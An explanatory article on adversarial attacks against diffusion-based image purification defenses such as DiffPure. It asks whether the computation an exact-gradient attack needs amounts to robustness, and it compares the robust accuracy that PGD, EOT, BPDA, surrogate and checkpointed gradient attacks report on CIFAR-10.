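# Does the computational cost of attacking a defense count as robustness?

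## What is a purification defense, and what does attacking one involve?

An image classifier can label ordinary photographs almost perfectly and still fail on one that someone has altered too slightly to notice. A purification defense is meant to undo such alterations by passing each image through a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, and giving the classifier the result instead of the original. The best-known purification defenses call that network a hundred times or more for every image. An attacker who wants the most damaging alteration has to trace its effect through all of those calls, which takes a great deal of computation. Researchers disagree about whether the amount of computation required provides any protection.

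### Adversarial examples and threat models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a machine learning system err. For images, the attacker's changes must be limited, because if the attacker could repaint a cat as a dog, labeling the result "dog" would not be an error. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The usual limit there is 8/255. Each pixel stores its red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. All 3,072 values in the picture may change at once.

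This limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). It does not restrict the processing, memory or money the attacker uses to search for the alteration. Those resources make up the compute budget, which is missing from most published claims of robustness.

A perturbation budget is one part of a threat model, the set of assumptions under which a defense is claimed to hold. Carlini and colleagues divide these assumptions into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker's goal may be any wrong label or a particular one, as when a malware author needs a malicious program to be labeled harmless. For images, the capability is usually the perturbation budget, ε. For the attacker's knowledge, the field follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. The standard attack is therefore white-box, which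 means the attacker knows everything about the defense in advance, including the weights of its networks, except any random numbers it draws afresh on each run.

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of a particular defense and is designed after that defense has been fully specified. Carlini and colleagues give little weight to other attacks, because existing attacks are tuned to older defenses and may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength.

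Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Ideally, each image would be tested against the worst alteration within ε, but there are too many alterations to check. Even counting only whole-number color values, one CIFAR-10 picture has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted versions. Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. A better attack might make it mislabel some of these, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, apart from sampling error.

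### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the benchmark attack for evaluating defenses. PGD works with a loss, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each of the 3,072 color values, the direction in which a small nudge would push the loss up. The attack is a loop:

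1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Run the image through the classifier, compute the loss, and work backward through the network to get the gradient.
3. Move every color value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2.

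In symbols, with x for the current image, y for its correct label, L for the loss, α for the step size and Π for the projection:

new x = Π( x + α · sign( ∇L(x, y) ) )

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, run the loop 100 times on CIFAR-10 with a step of 2/255. Four steps in one direction take a pixel value from its original to the limit of 8/255, so most of the run goes into revising whether each value should be raised or lowered.

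*Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) reports that PGD at 8/255 reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to zero. Mądry and colleagues also tested whether the loop gets stuck in poor solutions. For individual images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. But they tested ordinary networks, for which step 2 is quick and the gradient is informative.

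### Cleaning one image with a diffusion model

The main alternative to purification is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. Adversarial training often doesn't protect against kinds of alteration that the training left out. Purification doesn't change the classifier, so an operator can add it to an existing system without retraining.

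The running example here is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues built from a diffusion model in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. It can produce a new picture when it starts from pure noise and is applied many times, but DiffPure uses only the last part of that process. Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog".

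DiffPure first adds noise. A setting called t\* fixes the amount, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (nothing but noise), and for the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10 Nie and colleagues chose 0.1. This takes one line of arithmetic and no network:

noisy image = √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise

Here a falls from 1 toward 0 as t\* rises. On a common noise schedule, given in Lee and Kim (2023), *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, t\* = 0.1 keeps about 95% of the image's strength and adds noise with a standard deviation of roughly 0.32, if pixel values run from −1 to 1. The attacker's largest permitted change on the same scale is about 0.06, so the noise is about five times as large as the change it is meant to mask.

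DiffPure then cleans the picture by moving from t = 0.1 back to t = 0 in about 100 steps of 0.001. At each step, the diffusion network estimates how to make the current picture more like a clean photograph. The procedure shifts the picture slightly in that direction, adds a little fresh noise, and passes the result to the next step. After the last step, an ordinary classifier labels the picture in a single call, and if the cleaning has worked, the label is "cat" again.

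Nie and colleagues support the design with two theorems. The first shows that as noise is added to clean and attacked images, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions, a measure of how far apart they are, never grows. The second bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original. This bound rises with t\*, because heavy noise erases the image's content along with the attack. Consistent with the theorems, DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked images fell from 91.03% at t\* = 0.075 to 89.02% at t\* = 0.1 in their experiments, while robust accuracy first rose with t\* and then fell.

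The theorems make the idea plausible but don't show that it is secure. The first describes whole populations of images, and at t\* = 0.1 the populations are closer together but not identical. An attacker needs only one alteration per image that survives purification, and can search for it with full knowledge of the purifier. The second theorem's bound includes the full size of the attacker's perturbation and is smallest at t\* = 0, where there is no purification. It explains why too much noise is harmful, but the evidence that a moderate amount helps has to come from experiments. The experiments looked good, with a reported robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10, but later attacks lowered that figure.

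Purification can also be done without diffusion. Hill and colleagues use 1,500 Langevin steps, each of which nudges the image toward what a separately trained "energy" network scores as realistic and adds a little noise.

### Averaging over the randomness

Both methods draw fresh random numbers on every run, so the same altered cat image yields a slightly different cleaned image each time, and occasionally a different label. This makes plain PGD unreliable, because a gradient computed through one run shows how to fool the defense under that run's noise, and the noise will be different on the next run.

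The remedy came from work on physical objects, where an adversarial picture often stops working once someone prints it and photographs it from a new angle. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with an attack that maximizes its average success over many random angles, distances and lighting conditions. The method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), produced a 3D-printed turtle that was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

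In a purification defense, the random transformation is the purifier. The attacker runs the defense several times on the same image, computes a gradient through each run, and takes one PGD step along the average gradient. Averaging is valid because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Nie and colleagues used 20 runs, which multiplies the computation for each PGD step by 20, after finding that more runs did not lower robust accuracy further.

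Randomness also makes it harder to decide whether an attack has succeeded. Hill and colleagues treat the defended classifier as the average of its outputs over all possible runs, which is a fixed function of the image even though each run is random. They found many images whose label kept changing when they averaged about 10 runs but stayed correct when they averaged about 150. An evaluator who counts an attack as successful at the first wrong label is therefore partly measuring luck. To address this, Du and colleagues save the finished adversarial images and retest each one over 50 new runs.

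### Gradient masking

PGD relies on gradients, so a defense can stop it by making the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) calls this gradient masking and gives the example of replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored image and so has no useful gradient. The same paper demonstrates that an attacker can get around this by training a substitute model, attacking the substitute with ordinary gradients, and submitting the resulting images to the real target. A masked gradient can also be present but tiny, noisy or pointed in the wrong direction, and *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) stresses that a defender may cause any of this without intending or knowing it.

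Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the problem was. They examined nine defenses from a single conference, ICLR 2018, and found that seven depended on masking; their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. They sorted the causes into three types:

- operations that have no derivative or that break down numerically;
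- randomness at test time;
- long chains of network calls, each taking the last one's output, along which a gradient can shrink to nothing or blow up.

A purification defense has the randomness and the long chain by design.

Athalye and colleagues also introduced a shortcut, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the whole defense forward, but in the backward pass replaces the part that is hard to differentiate with a simpler function. For a purifier, the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged, which is roughly accurate because a purified image looks much like the original. BPDA takes little compute, and Lee and Kim note that most work on purification defenses had relied on it as the strongest available white-box test. But this approximation ignores everything the purifier does to the gradient, so a BPDA attack may fail because the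 defense is strong or because the approximation is poor.

A more recent case shows how far a masked gradient can inflate a result. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a classifier that makes randomly altered copies of each image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several of its layers. AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, left it with 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image they found a surface full of spikes, on which PGD has little hope of climbing steadily. Fixing the random numbers made the surface much smoother, and averaging over them smoothed it in part. PGD with 500 steps brought robust accuracy to 54%. Crafting the attack on a copy with a simpler rule for combining the predictions, then carrying the images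 over, brought it to 33%; EOT took it to 28%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss to 11%. Nothing about the defense changed between the first figure and the last. (An early version of their attack had a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size, a reminder that a measured value bounds the true one only if the attack keeps to ε.)

DiffPure does not fit the masking pattern neatly. Once the random numbers for a run are fixed, each of its hundred or so steps is an ordinary differentiable calculation, so the attacker's loss has an exact gradient through the whole defense for that draw of randomness. That gradient may even be useful. But the obvious way of computing it needs memory that grows with the number of steps, and for years evaluators mostly used substitutes. This raises the question of whether a defense is more secure, or only untested, when computing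 its gradient takes more resources than the evaluator has.

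## Why is an exact-gradient attack expensive, and how expensive is it?

The obvious way to compute an exact gradient through DiffPure is backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks. The computer runs the whole calculation forward, then works back from the loss to the image, reusing numbers it saved on the way. Saving those numbers for a hundred network calls can take far more memory than most graphics cards hold. A workaround uses less memory and still gives the exact gradient, but it takes some extra time. Repetition adds much more computation, because a thorough attack on one image needs about two thousand such gradients.

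### Why memory grows with the number of steps

Let x₀ be the noisy picture that DiffPure starts to clean, and x_T the cleaned picture after T steps. Each step applies a function D, which contains the diffusion network, to the current picture and a fresh draw of noise z:

xₖ = D(xₖ₋₁, zₖ), for k = 1, 2, …, T

The classifier turns x_T into a label, and the label gives the loss L. Write gₖ for the gradient of L with respect to xₖ, which for a CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. The chain rule connects each gradient to the one before it:

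gₖ₋₁ = Jₖᵀ gₖ

Here Jₖ is the table of derivatives of each output of step k with respect to each input. The attacker gets g_T from the classifier and applies the rule T times to reach g₀. DiffPure multiplies the attacker's image by √a when it adds the noise, so the gradient for that image is √a · g₀. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so this factor makes no difference.

Backpropagation never writes out the table Jₖ, which has more than nine million entries. It passes gₖ back through the network's operations in reverse order, using values computed in the forward pass. For example, if c = a · b and b was 5, a small change to a changes c by five times as much, so the backward pass needs the value of b. Software for computing gradients therefore saves a network's intermediate results, called activations, during the forward pass. The backward pass uses the activations from step 1 last, so they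 have to stay in memory until the end. T steps produce T sets of activations, so the memory grows in proportion to T.

An exact-gradient attack on large pictures needs a prohibitive amount of memory. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) wanted to alter photographs so that image generators could not easily learn from them, even after purification. With a 2 GB diffusion model working at 256 by 256 pixels, tracking gradients through five denoising steps took up to 25 GB of memory. If 2 GB of that is the model itself, which is stored only once, each step adds about 4.6 GB, and 100 steps would need about 460 GB. Yang and colleagues instead built their attack on the diffusion model's training loss.

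CIFAR-10 images are much smaller. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) measured the memory used by ordinary backpropagation on batches of 16 and found that each extra step added roughly 1.6 GB. At 30 steps, a batch no longer fit on a 49 GB card. Each step adds only about 100 MB per image, though, so a single image should get through 100 steps in about 10 GB if the memory divides evenly across the batch. This evidence suggests that ordinary backpropagation through a DiffPure-sized chain is possible for CIFAR-10, but only for a few images at a time, which leaves much of the card's speed unused. The energy-based defense of Hill and colleagues is harder to attack this way because it takes 1,500 steps, and Du and colleagues found that even one image no longer fit in memory beyond 150 steps.

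The attack's other repetitions don't have to increase memory use. An attacker can compute the 20 gradients of an EOT average one after another, keep a running total, and delete each set of activations before starting the next. PGD steps already run in sequence. EOT and PGD therefore need to multiply only the running time, whereas the number of purification steps multiplies memory use as well.

### Storing pictures and rebuilding steps

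Gradient checkpointing avoids the problem by discarding the activations and computing them again when the backward pass needs them. For a purifier it works like this:

1. Run all T steps forward without saving any activations. Keep only the picture after each step and the noise that the step used.
2. Run the classifier on the cleaned picture x_T and backpropagate through it in the ordinary way to get g_T.
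3. Take the stored picture x_T₋₁ and the stored noise z_T, and run step T again, this time saving its activations.
4. Pass g_T back through that one step to get g_T₋₁, then delete the activations.
5. Do the same for step T−1, and continue down to g₀.

Memory holds the activations of one step at a time, regardless of T. The noise is stored because rebuilding a step with new noise would produce a different image, and the derivatives would not match the original run. With the stored noise, each rebuilt step reproduces the original calculation, so the gradient is exact apart from rounding. Du and colleagues checked their version against ordinary backpropagation and found agreement to between six and seven decimal places.

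Du and colleagues describe this as constant memory, written O(1), as do Kang and colleagues. That description leaves out the stored pictures, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. At four bytes per value, a CIFAR-10 picture takes about 12 KB, so a hundred pictures and their noise take 2.5 MB. At 256 by 256 pixels the total is about 157 MB, which is still small compared with the 4.6 GB of activations for one step. Du and colleagues also move the stored pictures from the graphics card to the computer's main memory.

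Kang and colleagues use the same idea under the name of segment-wise forwarding-backwarding. Their measurements for a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, per gradient, show how well it works:

| Purification steps | Memory, ordinary | Memory, rebuilding | Time, ordinary | Time, rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14,491 MB | 2,773 MB | 0.45 s | 0.44 s |
| 10 | 23,735 MB | 2,731 MB | 0.83 s | 0.85 s |
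| 20 | 38,771 MB | 2,819 MB | 1.80 s | 1.82 s |
| 30 | did not fit | 2,884 MB | – | 2.67 s |
| 1,000 | did not fit | 3,941 MB | – | 85.81 s |

Checkpointing is older than diffusion models. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) credits it to *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2016). The 2016 method trades extra computation for lower memory use, a compromise that suits ordinary networks because each layer's output is large. Someone training a network of n layers can divide it into √n blocks of √n layers, store only the output of each block, and recompute the activations inside one block at a time. Memory use is then "sublinear" because it grows with √n rather than n, while the recomputation adds about one forward pass. For a hundred layers, memory holds about ten stored outputs and ten layers' worth of activations at once.

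Each step of a purifier passes a single picture to the next, and that picture contains everything the calculation needs to continue. For CIFAR-10, it is about 8,000 times smaller than the activations of the step that produced it. The attacker can therefore store every picture and rebuild the activations one step at a time. Lengthening the chain barely increases the memory an attack needs, because each extra step adds only a few kilobytes.

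### What one gradient costs in time

An attacker can estimate a gradient without backpropagation by slightly changing one color value at a time, running the defense, and measuring how the loss changes. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this takes 3,073 runs, one for each value and one for the unaltered picture. Backpropagation gets the same information with only as much computation as a few runs.

For each multiplication c = a · b in the forward calculation, the backward pass does one multiplication and one addition for a's share of the gradient, and the same for b's. For each forward addition, it does two additions. So for any calculation made of additions and multiplications, computing the result and its complete gradient takes at most five times as many operations as computing the result alone, however many inputs there are. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved a bound of this kind in 1983, and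 Andreas Griewank and Andrea Walther's textbook *Evaluating Derivatives* calls it the cheap gradient principle. The bound holds for a purifier of any length, so a defender can't exceed it by adding steps.

A common rule of thumb for neural networks is that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. Most of the work in a layer's forward pass is multiplying its input by its weights. The backward pass does two multiplications of that size, one to get the gradient for the input and one to get the gradient for the weights. An attacker doesn't need the weight gradient, because the weights are fixed, and skipping it brings the backward pass closer to the computation of one forward pass. The factor of two is therefore a cautious estimate for an attack.

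On that figure, an ordinary gradient takes as long as three runs of the defense, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. Checkpointing adds a fourth run to rebuild the values it didn't store. In theory, it saves nearly all the memory but takes a third longer.

The measured overheads fall both above and below this estimate. Du and colleagues report that checkpointing roughly doubled the time, which they attribute to recomputation, but recomputation alone would do that only if the backward pass took no time. They measured the energy-based defense with a single image. With so little work in each step, fixed overheads such as moving images on and off the GPU may explain much of the difference, but this is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured the overhead in the same way on DiffPure. Kang and colleagues used 16 images at a time and found almost no overhead, as the table shows.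 They attribute this to the backward pass taking much longer than the forward pass, so that an additional forward pass makes little difference. At the usual ratio of two to one, the additional time should have been clearly noticeable.

A third more time is a reasonable middle figure. Neither measurement suggests that the overhead grows faster than the number of steps. In Kang and colleagues' table, a 200-fold increase in steps, from 5 to 1,000, multiplies the time by 195.

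### Eight thousand runs per image

The whole attack is now easy to add up. Suppose the attacker takes 100 PGD steps and averages over 20 runs of the defense at each one, as Du and colleagues did:

100 PGD steps × 20 EOT samples × 4 runs per gradient = 8,000 runs of the defense

If the attacker skips the gradients for the weights, the total is closer to 6,000 runs. If checkpointing doubles the time of an ordinary three-run gradient, the total is 12,000. Retesting the finished image over 50 new runs, as Du and colleagues recommend, adds less than 1%. Eight thousand runs is a lot of computation for one picture, but it is only about 2¹³, while designers of modern ciphers aim for about 2¹²⁸.

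Li and colleagues give a count that looks very different but agrees. They say the attack has to query the diffusion network 400,000 times for one image, which is the product of their 200 PGD steps, 20 EOT samples and 100 purifier steps. This counts one forward run for each gradient and leaves out the rebuilding and the backward pass. With 100 PGD steps, the attack would need 200,000 queries, or 2,000 runs of the defense. At four runs per gradient, the total is again 8,000.

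The attack is less daunting when measured in hours. Du and colleagues report 18 minutes per image against DiffPure, and they did their CIFAR-10 work on workstation graphics cards with 12 GB of memory. Timings from Kang and colleagues provide a rough check. At their rate, a gradient through 100 steps takes about 8.7 seconds for a batch of 16 images, or just over half a second per image, so 2,000 gradients for one image take about 18 minutes. The exact match is partly luck, because the cards and software were different and Kang and colleagues appear to have left the initial forward run out of their timing. Still, the figures suggest that the attack takes on the order of minutes per image, on equipment that many people own.

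An attacker who wants one photograph misclassified has to attack only that photograph, while an evaluator who wants to report a percentage has to attack hundreds. Du and colleagues needed nine days for an experiment on 510 images (somewhat longer than 18 minutes each would imply). All 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set would take 125 days at 18 minutes each. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, they reduced the test to 100 images and 50 PGD steps and used cards with 32 GB of memory. Much of the computation that the literature calls prohibitive is therefore needed to evaluate the defense on many images, and breaking it for one image takes far less.

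The figure of 8,000 counts runs of the defense, so it doesn't depend on how many steps the purifier takes. Doubling the number of steps doubles the time for both the attack and every ordinary use of the defense, and using fewer steps shortens both. Li and colleagues ran their main experiments with only five larger cleaning steps, which cuts the network queries per image from 400,000 to 20,000. They report that the attack then takes about as much computation as AutoAttack.

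Some of the 8,000 runs may also be unnecessary. Du and colleagues plotted the loss for one image during an attack and found that it leveled off after about 20 PGD steps. If that image is typical, an attacker could stop there and use about 1,600 runs. But one image is weak evidence, and an evaluator has good reason to continue after the loss seems to level off.

### Cheaper substitutes

Before researchers applied checkpointing to purifiers, they relied on approximations. All of these save memory, and some also save time. What each one discards matters because they are still in use.

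The simplest method, BPDA, replaces every Jₖ with the identity, so g₀ equals g_T. This needs about one run of the defense per gradient, or 2,000 for the whole attack, but the gradient carries no information about which changes would survive purification. An attacker can use a better stand-in than the identity, but Yang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues both say good ones are hard to find.

Du and colleagues point out that BPDA gives the exact gradient for Hill and colleagues' energy-based defense. Each cleaning step moves the picture along the slope of an energy function. The network computing that function used activation functions made of straight pieces, so the slope is constant within each piece and a small change to the picture passes through the step unaltered. An exact gradient is therefore not necessarily informative. To get a more informative one, Du and colleagues trained and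 attacked a version of the network with smooth activations, so their exact-gradient results for this defense are for a close variant of the published one.

Lee and Kim proposed the surrogate process, which relies on the fact that a diffusion sampler can remove the same total amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. The attacker builds a shorter version of the purifier, backpropagates through it, and uses the gradient against the full-length defense. Using fewer steps reduces both time and memory. In Du and colleagues' comparison, this attack took about 4 minutes per image, compared with 18 for the exact gradient. The gradient is exact for the short purifier, which is a slightly different function from the full one. How much this matters depends on how closely a few large steps approximate many small ones, which an attacker cannot tell in advance. The short version also adds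 random noise fewer times, which makes its gradients steadier and may even help the attack a little.

Lee and Kim advised backpropagating through the full defense where memory allows and using the surrogate where it doesn't. Checkpointing has removed most of the memory limit, so the remaining reason to use the surrogate is that it is more than four times faster. That is a good reason for a first test of a new defense, but the surrogate produces a weaker attack than the exact gradient does. The robust accuracy comparisons in the next section show how much weaker.

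The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues originally used to test DiffPure, is the most mathematically elegant of the substitutes. It treats purification as a continuous process governed by a stochastic differential equation, which describes how the picture drifts and jitters at each instant. The gradient follows a related equation. A numerical solver starts with the cleaned picture and its gradient g_T and runs both equations back to the noisy picture. It recomputes the intermediate pictures along the way, so it doesn't need to store them.

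The adjoint method gives the exact gradient only in theory, because the real defense moves in steps of finite size and a solver working backward does not land exactly on the images that the forward run passed through. It computes derivatives at slightly wrong points, and each error carries over into the next step. Lee and Kim note that the method's performance depends on its solver. On a different defense, where memory allowed ordinary backpropagation, they found that ordinary gradients gave a stronger attack. Kang and colleagues observe that the adjoint method also doesn't apply to purifiers that consist of a fixed series of discrete steps. It was also slower when Du and colleagues timed it, taking 23 minutes per image, five more than the exact gradient, though they say larger batches might narrow the gap. There seems to be little reason to use it now that checkpointing saves the same memory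 without the error.

Whether DiffAttack belongs among the substitutes is disputed. It computes the gradient in segments, using the same chain rule as checkpointing, and Kang and colleagues present this as a way to save memory without approximating. They also add a "deviated-reconstruction" loss to the usual classification loss that the attack maximizes. The added loss measures how far the pictures in the cleaning phase have moved from the pictures at the same noise level in the noising phase. Increasing this distance spoils the reconstruction and gives the attacker a signal partway along the chain, where the classifier's signal may have faded after passing through thousands of layers.

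Du and colleagues object that DiffAttack does not compute a true gradient. Their objection to its added loss is weak, because an attacker may maximize any loss that works and can still compute its exact gradient. Their more serious objection is that, for continuous purifiers such as DiffPure, the DiffAttack code uses the adjoint method, with all its errors. For discrete purifiers, they print a few lines of the code as evidence of approximation, but those lines multiply an incoming gradient by the derivative of the noising step, as the chain rule requires. Elsewhere in the same paper, they list DiffAttack among earlier work that implements exact backpropagation. The fairest reading is that the published algorithm is exact but the code departs from it for at least one kind of purifier. An evaluator who reuses attack code should compare its gradients with ordinary backpropagation on a chain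 short enough to fit in memory.

An attack that uses exact gradients can also fail if it takes too few PGD steps or averages over too few runs. Li and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier attack that Huanran Chen and colleagues ran on DiffPure, which used checkpointing to get the full gradient. Li and colleagues tested their own settings for the same weakness by doubling the EOT samples from 20 to 40 and, separately, the PGD steps from 200 to 400. Neither change made a measurable difference.

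## What happened to measured robustness when researchers paid the cost?

Researchers were describing strong attacks as too computationally demanding years before anyone purified images with a diffusion model. Among the ICLR 2018 defenses they examined, Athalye and colleagues found two whose developers had dismissed a stronger attack partly because of the computation it would need. Attacks that needed less computation then broke both defenses. DiffPure, which purifies images with a diffusion model, withstood the less demanding kind of attack, so researchers had to work out how changes to an image pass through the purifier. As they did so, DiffPure's measured robust accuracy fell from about 71% to about 42%.

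### Two attacks that seemed infeasible in 2018

PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, is an early purification defense. It uses a generative model that predicts a picture's color values one at a time, each from the values before it. PixelDefend goes through the incoming image in the same order and replaces each value with the most likely one in a narrow range around it. Song and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, which is about 8/255. They dismissed attacking the whole pipeline because the gradient would have to pass back through the entire chain of predictions, which would take a great deal of computation and might make the gradient vanish.

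Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid backpropagating through PixelDefend's long chain of computations, and robust accuracy fell to 9%. They replaced the original generative model with a newer one of the same kind because a trained copy was available. They also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found the combination no more robust than the classifier alone.

The other defense, by Xie and colleagues, protects an ImageNet classifier by resizing each 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placing it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. This allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. The strongest attack Xie and colleagues tried targeted a small, fixed set of these combinations, and the classifier still correctly labeled 32.8% of the images it had labeled correctly before the attack. They wrote that an attack on a larger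 set would be "computationally impossible" and might not converge.

An attacker doesn't need to run all 12,500 combinations, because a modest random sample gives a usable estimate of the average gradient. Athalye and colleagues used EOT, which draws a new sample at every step, so the attack can't overfit to one fixed set of combinations. They think the earlier attack had that weakness. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though they made the attack harder than usual by aiming for a particular wrong label and counting a success only if the classifier was wrong in all 10 runs.

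The defenders may have been right about how much computation the attacks they had in mind would take. Differentiating through all of PixelDefend would have taken a lot, and so would optimizing against every resizing pattern at once. But each estimate covered only one method, and another method succeeded with much less computation. These two cases are therefore evidence against trusting a defender's claim that an attack is infeasible. They are weaker evidence about a defense for which every known shortcut fails.

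Shortcuts such as BPDA sometimes fail. Athalye and colleagues also used BPDA to attack Defense-GAN, a purifier tested on handwritten digits, and it succeeded on only 45% of the images. BPDA was even less successful against DiffPure.

### DiffPure under better attacks

Three groups report that DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 81% and 86% under BPDA at 8/255, not far below its accuracy on unattacked images. Nie and colleagues had already used a stronger attack when they introduced DiffPure. They combined AutoAttack with gradients from the adjoint method and reported 70.64% robust accuracy, or 71.29% with a larger classifier.

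Lee and Kim changed both parts of that attack. They replaced the adjoint gradients with gradients from the surrogate process, which backpropagates through a shortened purifier, and they replaced AutoAttack with PGD and EOT. They tested 512 images over five runs, with 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples. The table combines their results with Nie and colleagues' original figure, which is at the top left:

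| Gradients | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Switching from AutoAttack to PGD, or from adjoint to surrogate gradients, did little on its own. PGD was no better than AutoAttack when both used adjoint gradients, and AutoAttack with surrogate gradients still left robust accuracy at about 64%. Together, the two changes lowered robust accuracy by 24 points. Neither required an exact gradient through the full purifier.

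Exact gradients lowered measured robustness further, but by much less than the surrogate attack had. Li and colleagues attacked 512 images three times, with 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples, and measured 45.83%. They list 51.13% under the surrogate attack and 71.29%, from Nie and colleagues, under the adjoint attack. On these figures, the surrogate attack accounts for about 20 points of the 25-point fall, and exact gradients for the other five.

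Du and colleagues attacked 510 images with exact gradients, 100 steps and 20 EOT samples, then retested the finished images over 50 new runs. Robust accuracy was 41.76% with ordinary PGD and 42.75% with APGD, a version that adjusts its own step size. It was 50.59% with the surrogate attack on the same images. The comparison is flawed because accuracy on unattacked images was lower in the surrogate test, 87% rather than 93%. Du and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate's shorter cleaning process, so the defense may have differed slightly between the two tests. Still, both groups found the exact gradient stronger, by five to nine points.

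The adjoint attack was the slowest of the three and also the weakest. When Du and colleagues retested it on 100 images, DiffPure labeled 91.67% correctly, compared with 93.33% without an attack. The much faster surrogate attack made DiffPure mislabel a large share of the images. Nie and colleagues' much lower figure of 70.64% may count as failures some images that DiffPure happened to mislabel once during the attack but would usually label correctly.

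The earlier checkpointed attack by Huanran Chen and colleagues, which Li and colleagues think used too few steps or samples, left measured robustness at 53.52%. It was slightly weaker than the approximate surrogate attack with enough of both. Li and colleagues' own attack left measured robustness at 45.64% with twice the EOT samples and 46.16% with twice the PGD steps.

The computation needed for the exact gradient hid some of DiffPure's weakness, but mostly indirectly. Researchers believed the exact gradient was too demanding to compute, so they used a poor substitute that turned out to be slower. A better substitute would have revealed most of the weakness immediately.

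Other work supports the direction of these results. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used checkpointed exact gradients with PGD, and found that DiffPure and GDMP performed worse than claimed. GDMP is a related defense that steers the cleaning so that the result stays close to the input image. Lee and Kim measured its robustness at 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% under the surrogate attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), in its survey of earlier results, also describes the robustness gains from diffusion models as overestimated.

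### The dispute over DiffAttack

Kang and colleagues reported in 2023 that DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%. They describe a test on 512 images with 100 steps and 20 EOT samples, averaged over three random seeds. If the 46.88% figure is right, Du and colleagues' exact gradients lowered accuracy by only about four or five more points. But when Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack themselves and retested the images it produced, DiffPure still labeled 61.57% correctly.

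Part of the gap comes from how each group judged success. The 61.57% figure is for a defense that averages its output over 50 runs. When Du and colleagues gave each image only one new run, the figure was 55.49%. Averaging favors whichever label most runs produce. If DiffPure mislabels an altered image in 40% of runs, an attack judged on a single run succeeds 40% of the time, but over 50 runs the correct label will usually win. If DiffPure mislabels the image in 60% of runs, averaging will usually produce the wrong label.

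Averaging therefore raised DiffPure's accuracy against DiffAttack by six points, but lowered it against the exact-gradient attack, from 45.69% to 42.75%. This suggests that DiffPure was wrong only some of the time on many of DiffAttack's images, while the exact-gradient attack more often made a wrong label the most common one across runs. A comparison based on single runs would understate this advantage of the exact gradient.

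Even so, 55.49% is almost nine points above the published 46.88%. Du and colleagues attribute the gap to counting an image as broken at its first wrong label. Kang and colleagues had noted that one misclassification doesn't show that an image is usually misclassified, and their attack keeps working on images that the defense has already mislabeled. But continuing the attack after a lucky error is different from retesting the result on new random numbers.

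All six of DiffAttack's published CIFAR-10 results against this type of purifier are multiples of 1/64, to the two decimal places given. For example, 46.88% is 30 images out of 64, and 45.31% is 29. Averages of three runs on 512 images would rarely all fall on such fractions, whereas a test on 64 images would always produce them. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the sample was smaller than Kang and colleagues describe. That is a reason to treat the figures with caution, since chance can easily shift a result on 64 images by six points. A small sample also gave a different result in Du and colleagues' own paper, where robustness under their exact-gradient attack averaged 57% on a set of 60 images, compared with 42% on the full 510.

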